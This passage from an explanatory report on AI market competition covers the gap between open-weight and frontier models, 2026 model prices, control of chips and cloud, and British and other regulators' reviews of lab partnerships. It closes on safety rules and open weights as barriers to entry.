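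Other measurements show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index for models released from January 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private. This suggests that open models look closer to the frontier on tests their developers can prepare for. All of these figures are consistent with the fast-following argument, but a customer whose work resembles the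 private tests may have to wait most of a year for an open model that matches the current frontier.

Many customers don't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. OpenRouter isn't representative, since most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. The index is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so nine equal firms would produce roughly the same figure. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Both the OpenRouter ranking and the index cover firms that are already selling.

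Open weights create one market that comes close to Baumol's conditions. Once a lab has published a model, another company can rent chips and sell access to it with very little sunk cost, if the licence allows. The threat of entry probably keeps the price of running such a model near cost, even if few companies offer it, and the model stays available even if the lab that made it fails. But very large models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, are harder to host.

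Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models put a ceiling on frontier prices. The ceiling can be high, because a customer will pay up to the open model's price plus whatever the better model's lead is worth to them. In their example, a million tokens of output cost $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6, about 22 times as much.

### Ways the pressure could weaken

This ceiling depends on labs continuing to release the weights of good models. Meta released its Llama weights for years but withheld those of Muse Spark, and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward withholding weights too. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. Other moves, including Amazon's Ergo, are toward open weights, but a lab that spends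 more on each model has more to lose by giving it away.

Leading labs could also stop selling their best models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead might earn more by keeping its best model for its own products, which competitors could not match using older technology. The lab would lose revenue from selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." If a lab did withhold its best model, followers could not train on the model's answers, and customers would have no price to compare. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so the true gap may be wider than the public one.

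An incumbent can also be selective about what it discloses. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an incumbent lab that sets a fee and a degree of openness, and a customer that adapts the lab's model for its own application. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model. By then the customer has learned to work with the incumbent's model, and much of that knowledge is useless with another. But the tools, documentation and anything else the incumbent has published also make the entrant's model easier to adopt.

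If the customer learns little from using the model, the incumbent publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If the customer learns more, the incumbent keeps the fee high and restricts openness to make switching too expensive. If the customer learns a lot, the incumbent cuts the fee to encourage heavy use, and can then be more open because experience with the model keeps the customer from leaving. Forcing full openness can backfire in this last case. The incumbent can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee immediately, and the customer may be worse off.

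The main version of the model takes the entrant's arrival as given, so it shows how an incumbent can stop an entrant from winning a customer, but not how it can keep the entrant out of the market. Still, a lab that expected to win no customers would have little reason to pay for training. The low fee is also a reason to doubt that low prices are a sign of contestability. In the model, a future rival pushes the price down only because the incumbent expects to earn the money back from a customer who finds it hard to leave.

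### What happened to prices

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen much faster than the price of the best model. Labs charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). The table tracks the 2026 prices of models at or near the frontier.

| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | before June | $5 | $25 |
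| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $5 | $25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $4 | $20 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 on the index Raschka used, so performance that cost $50 in June cost $10 in October. The price of the highest-scoring model moved less steadily. It doubled with Fable 5, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring model on another index in October was Opus 5.5, at $20. Prices per token can mislead, because some models need more tokens for the same job. *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* (降噪NoNoise, 2026), a Chinese newsletter article on the price war, cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 5 came within half a percentage point of Fable 5 on a coding benchmark at half the cost per task.

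In July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheap models within eight days. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported on July 15 that OpenAI was considering a 75 percent price cut on its flagship software. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output, and the price of its mid-sized model, Terra, by 20 percent. It left the flagship's price unchanged and raised the price of the flagship's faster version, according to the Chinese news report *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (凤凰网, 2026).

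Competition explains this pattern well. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) cites OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, where Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. OpenAI cut prices most where cheap rivals were strongest. It had also expected Anthropic to lower its prices, according to reporting cited by 降噪NoNoise. All of these firms already had models on sale.

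Falling costs explain more of the long decline than of the July cuts. 降噪NoNoise reports that running costs fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Stanford's AI Index published the same figure in 2025, but calculated it from the prices customers paid, so the drop could reflect thinner margins as well as lower costs. OpenAI cut Luna's price five weeks after announcing it, and the model's running cost is unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in that time. Either the old price was far above the cost of running the model, which the threat of entry should have prevented, or the new price is below that cost.

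Labs can sell below cost because investors or a parent company can cover the loss. 降噪NoNoise thinks labs are trying to outlast each other financially, taking losses to win customers before switching becomes expensive, and that only a few will survive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think customers can switch by changing a setting, which would make this a poor strategy. Anthropic expected its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, and then a return to losses later in the year. These totals don't show whether it sells below cost, because a lab can charge more than it costs to run its models and still lose money overall because of research spending. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings on staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

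Open-weight models make it harder for a lab to drive out rivals with low prices and raise prices later, because a price war can't remove a model that customers have already downloaded. The strategy could still work at the frontier, because the surviving labs would know that a lab that dropped out would have to pay for research and training again to return.

Fable 5 comes closest to testing whether a lab keeps its prices down when it has no close rival. When Anthropic released the model in June, it led on many benchmarks and was priced at twice as much as Opus 4.8. Part of the increase may reflect higher costs, since Fable 5 was a much larger model. But on July 24, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic offered nearly the same capability as Fable 5 at half the price.

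## Who controls chips, cloud, customers and the rules of entry

Every lab that has reached the frontier needed chips and a way to sell to customers, and most also needed a cloud company. Some of the firms that supply these also make models. So the market for models can have many sellers and falling prices, and a new entrant may still depend on a competitor to get in.

In the invented market, an outsider could rent equipment for $100 million a year, just as the monopolist did, and this kept the price at $3. If the monopolist instead owned all the equipment and charged outsiders $180 million, it could keep charging the monopoly price of $7. An outsider that undercut that price would earn slightly less than $180 million before paying the rent, so it would lose money. Outsiders couldn't enter on equal terms, even though the monopolist hadn't refused to deal with them. Economists call this foreclosure,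 the use of a vital input to shut out rivals.

Vertical integration, in which one firm owns several stages of supply or ties them together by contract, can also lower prices. With the same customers but no rent, a single monopolist with costs of $1 a unit charges $7. If one monopolist makes an input for $1 and another turns it into the product at no further cost, the first charges $7 for the input and the second charges customers $10, because each adds its own margin. A merger between them would lower the price to $7.

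### Chips and cloud

Nvidia has 80 to 92 percent of the AI chip market, depending on the segment, according to *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026). The table compares concentration across the layers of the supply chain, using an index on which American agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The figure for AI chips is a minimum, calculated by squaring Nvidia's lowest estimated share. The other index figures come from Akimitsu.

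| Layer | Index | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | One company |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | One company does close to 90 percent |
| AI chips | at least 6,400 | Nvidia has at least 80 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Three companies |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 percent |
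| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | About a dozen companies |

The last two figures may be too reassuring. The cloud figure covers ordinary business computing as well, and few cloud companies can offer enough connected chips to train a frontier model. For models, much depends on which customers one counts. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40 percent of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,770. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.)

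A supplier with few competitors may still lack the motive or the means to exclude a lab. ASML, which makes the chip-printing machines, took a major stake in the French lab Mistral in September 2025, but it sells its machines to chip manufacturers, so it has little opportunity to favour one lab over another. Nvidia mostly benefits when more labs bid for its chips, although it has invested in some labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a stronger motive, because their own models compete with those of their cloud customers. They could refuse to sell capacity to a rival, charge it more, or make it wait when chips are scarce.

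Akimitsu thinks the danger further up the supply chain is losing access to these inputs, since each is too small a part of the final cost for its price to matter much. Many of the suppliers are also foreign or state-controlled, so antitrust law can't reach them. Chinese labs already face this problem because American export controls limit their access to Nvidia's best chips. They depend more on a government's permission than on a competitor's.

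Cloud companies have kept selling to rival labs. Google, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic even though Gemini and Claude compete directly. The clearest obstacle at this layer is Nvidia's software, CUDA. Küsters and Kullas describe it as a private standard with hundreds of specialised libraries, and a lab that leaves it has to re-engineer much of its code. Labs adopted CUDA because it saves them a lot of work.

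Integration can add a competitor, as it did when Google, a model maker, moved into chips. Google designed its chips for its own use and trains Gemini on them, but also rents them to others. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of them. Other labs thus gained an alternative to Nvidia, though Küsters and Kullas found that Nvidia's dominance had still increased. The alternative is limited because a lab that switches to Google's chips is buying from a direct rival, and those chips need the same scarce packaging and memory as Nvidia's.

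### Investments and contracts

A cloud company can also gain influence over a lab by paying for its growth. It might learn the lab's plans, discourage a sale to a competitor, or insist that the lab use only its cloud. Even a passive stake can weaken competition. If Google owned 10 percent of a rival lab, every dollar of profit the lab lost to Gemini would cost Google ten cents.

The terms with Anthropic were looser. According to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic agreed, on a non-exclusive basis, to use Amazon's chips and offer its models through Amazon's cloud. Amazon also gained the right to hear first about any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* describes non-voting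 shares and similar non-exclusive agreements with Google, Alphabet's main business. Having two suppliers makes it harder for either one to force worse terms on Anthropic.

These deals have also made entry possible. A bank would be unlikely to lend billions of dollars against an untrained model, but a cloud company can judge the technology and gets some of its money back when the developer rents its computers. Amazon and Anthropic also agreed to develop future chips together, which could make Amazon a stronger competitor to Nvidia.

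### Reaching customers

A new lab with a good model may still struggle to sell it to a company that already has an assistant in its office software. Microsoft includes Copilot Chat in many business licences at no extra charge, according to an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) in a submission to the CMA. A rival then has to persuade the customer to pay for something it seems to have already. The bundle does benefit customers, who can use the assistant inside their documents and have one less supplier to vet. So far bundling has not kept rivals out. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic led the enterprise market without owning an office suite.

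Labs also control access to their own models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, while Google and OpenAI forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. According to Brookings, Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it, and cut off OpenAI later that year. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Such bans can protect a lab's investment in research from rivals that train on its model's answers. But Anthropic's terms are broad enough to cover an independent company whose application competes with one of Anthropic's.

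Brookings doubts that cutting off an application developer would work now, because several labs sell equally capable models and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. If all the closed labs refused to supply the developer, open-weight models would be its only alternative.

### The British review

In September 2023, the CMA published its first report on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It said entry would depend on access to data, computing power, expertise and capital. Much was still uncertain, including whether developers would need proprietary data, whether only the largest models would be good enough, and whether open-source models would keep up.

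By April 2024 its tone had changed. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, said "we have real concerns", as the CMA announced at the time. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) set out three linked risks:

- Firms that control inputs such as computing power could restrict access to them.
- Firms that control routes to customers could steer the choice of model.
- Partnerships could extend the power of firms that are already strong.

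The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The count is evidence of close ties between these companies and the labs, but not of harm. The CMA accepted that some of the ties might be essential to independent developers. *Oops AI did it again* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, pointed out that developers had released over 120 models since the first report, which looked on its face like healthy competition.

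The CMA also settled on six principles, which JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* lists as access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The first four, which bear directly on entry, are access to inputs without undue restriction, a variety of models and business models, freedom to switch, and no anti-competitive bundling or favouring of a firm's own products. The principles aren't binding, so the CMA had to rely on its existing powers, beginning with merger control.

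| Arrangement | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Outside the merger rules, May 2024 | Microsoft's holding was under 1 percent |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | A merger, but Inflection had little presence in Britain |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside the rules, September 2024 | Too few British sales |
| Google and Anthropic | Outside the rules, November 2024 | No material influence over Anthropic |
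| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside the rules, March 2025 | Material influence, but no change to actual control |

In the Amazon case, Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two firms together did not supply a quarter of any good or service in Britain. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Tests like these are poorly suited to potential competition because a firm that might become an important rival often has few sales yet. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a deal where one party has a third of a British market and over £350 million in British turnover, provided the other has some link to Britain.

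The Inflection decision shows that hiring a team can count as a merger. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024) explains that the CMA gave considerable weight to Microsoft hiring Inflection's core staff and gaining access to Inflection's intellectual property.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months on its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, but the CMA found that this influence had not become control. In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, the two companies changed their agreement, which made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computing power. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports that the CMA took recent changes into account. Joel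 Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision was not a "clean bill of health". Critics attributed the decision to political pressure on the CMA.

The CMA has since turned to cloud services and business software. It announced that Microsoft and Amazon took steps in March 2026 on the fees customers pay to move data out of their clouds and on making different services work together. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) describes the CMA's decision not to investigate the two companies' clouds for now as a surprise. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) says that by October the regulator thought more could be done to improve customers' choice of cloud.

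On October 16 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let it impose rules on the company's conduct. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA pointed to barriers to switching and was looking at bundling and at Copilot's rivals. The CMA must make a final decision by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). The CMA's most advanced case bearing on AI therefore concerns the route to customers, nearly three years after it named its three risks.

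### What other authorities found

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reached similar conclusions in a June 2024 opinion. It worried about dependence on Nvidia's chips and CUDA, and about large technology companies' minority stakes in labs. In a January 2025 report, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. They found that labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and warned that the deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and give investors sensitive information about them.

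The European Commission joined the British and American authorities in a July 2024 statement that named much the same risks as the CMA had. The Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In December 2025 it opened a case about access to customers, over Meta's policy of barring other companies' general AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service.

The OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, is more positive about models. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent. Over three years, the number of developers with a model that was the best available at its price rose from two to eight, and a model typically kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks from chips, cloud and vertical integration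 to grow. It recommends easier access to inputs, services that work together, and scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships.

The authorities agree on where the danger lies but have mostly produced studies and warnings. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that lasting market power and demonstrable harm have not appeared despite years of predictions. Küsters and Kullas reviewed their own March 2024 predictions and partly agree. Models had become notably more competitive than they expected, but their concerns about computing power proved accurate.

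The critics seem right about models so far, but it is harder to say what would have happened without the inquiries. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes that material parts of the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership changed during the British inquiry. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to loosen the partnership, because it wanted more computing power from other suppliers. Today's low model prices are weak evidence about whether a future entrant could get chips, because the labs charging those prices already have them.

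### Safety rules as a barrier

Even an entrant with chips and customers may need a government's approval. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later, the investor Marc Andreessen made Stigler's argument about AI, saying that some company leaders wanted a cartel protected by government. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. A company can gain from a rule and still sincerely believe in it, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good.

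Licensing raises the strongest concern about entry because an agency can refuse applicants outright. In the 40 years before deregulation, the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new trunk airlines. Testing and reporting duties are milder, but they add a fixed cost, much of it sunk because a lab can't resell its test results. According to Linklaters, the CMA cautioned that regulatory duties could make it harder for smaller firms to compete.

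Current laws try to limit this effect with thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

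The thresholds exempt many newcomers. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below both. Jared Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that a newcomer might reach the frontier without SB 53 applying to it. Newcomers with rich parents have succeeded most often. The revenue test helps them less, but they can easily afford to comply.

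Reliable cost estimates are scarce. A study for the European Commission's original proposal put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, but this was for high-risk products such as hiring software. If a frontier lab needed 20 specialists at $500,000 each, a generous estimate, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 7 percent of the cost of the $140 million training run priced earlier, and a smaller share once research is included. But a run that just crosses the European threshold would cost only about $14 million at the same prices, so the burden could be serious for a lab training at that scale.

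An entrant may have to spend more on copyright than on safety compliance. Küsters and Kullas cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025, about $3,000 per work. The case concerned pirated copies, so it doesn't show what lawful data would cost, but the sum would pay for ten training runs at about $150 million each.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to outside checks under the White House accord of September 2026. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so it currently adds costs for these six companies but not for newcomers. It could become a barrier to entry if governments or large customers later refuse to buy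 from unaudited labs, especially if the standards suit the way the six already work.

Competition itself is also a reason for safety rules. A lab pays for its own testing, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. In a market with thin margins, a lab that spends more on precautions its customers don't notice has to charge more or earn less than its rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and found that adding more teams can increase the risk of disaster. Their model leaves out lawsuits and customers who value reliability, both of which give labs some reason to be careful. Still, a rule that applies to every frontier lab removes the advantage of skipping tests, and at the costs estimated here it would probably deter few serious entrants.

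### Open weights

Open-weight models make entry easier and limit what closed labs can charge. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A closed lab that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can block requests or withdraw the model.

The AI Act exempts some open models from paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. A regulator could go further and require tests before the weights are released, or a delay for models with dangerous capabilities. A delay would give defenders time to fix software flaws that the model could help attackers find, but it would also give closed labs more time without an open rival. If open models are already four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, another six-month delay would roughly double the gap.

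Such a rule would protect the public only if equally dangerous weights weren't available elsewhere. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so a country that restricted only its own developers would lose some competition and gain little safety. An agreement between the main producing countries would work better, but they would have to reach it before the weights were released, because they couldn't remove the copies afterward.
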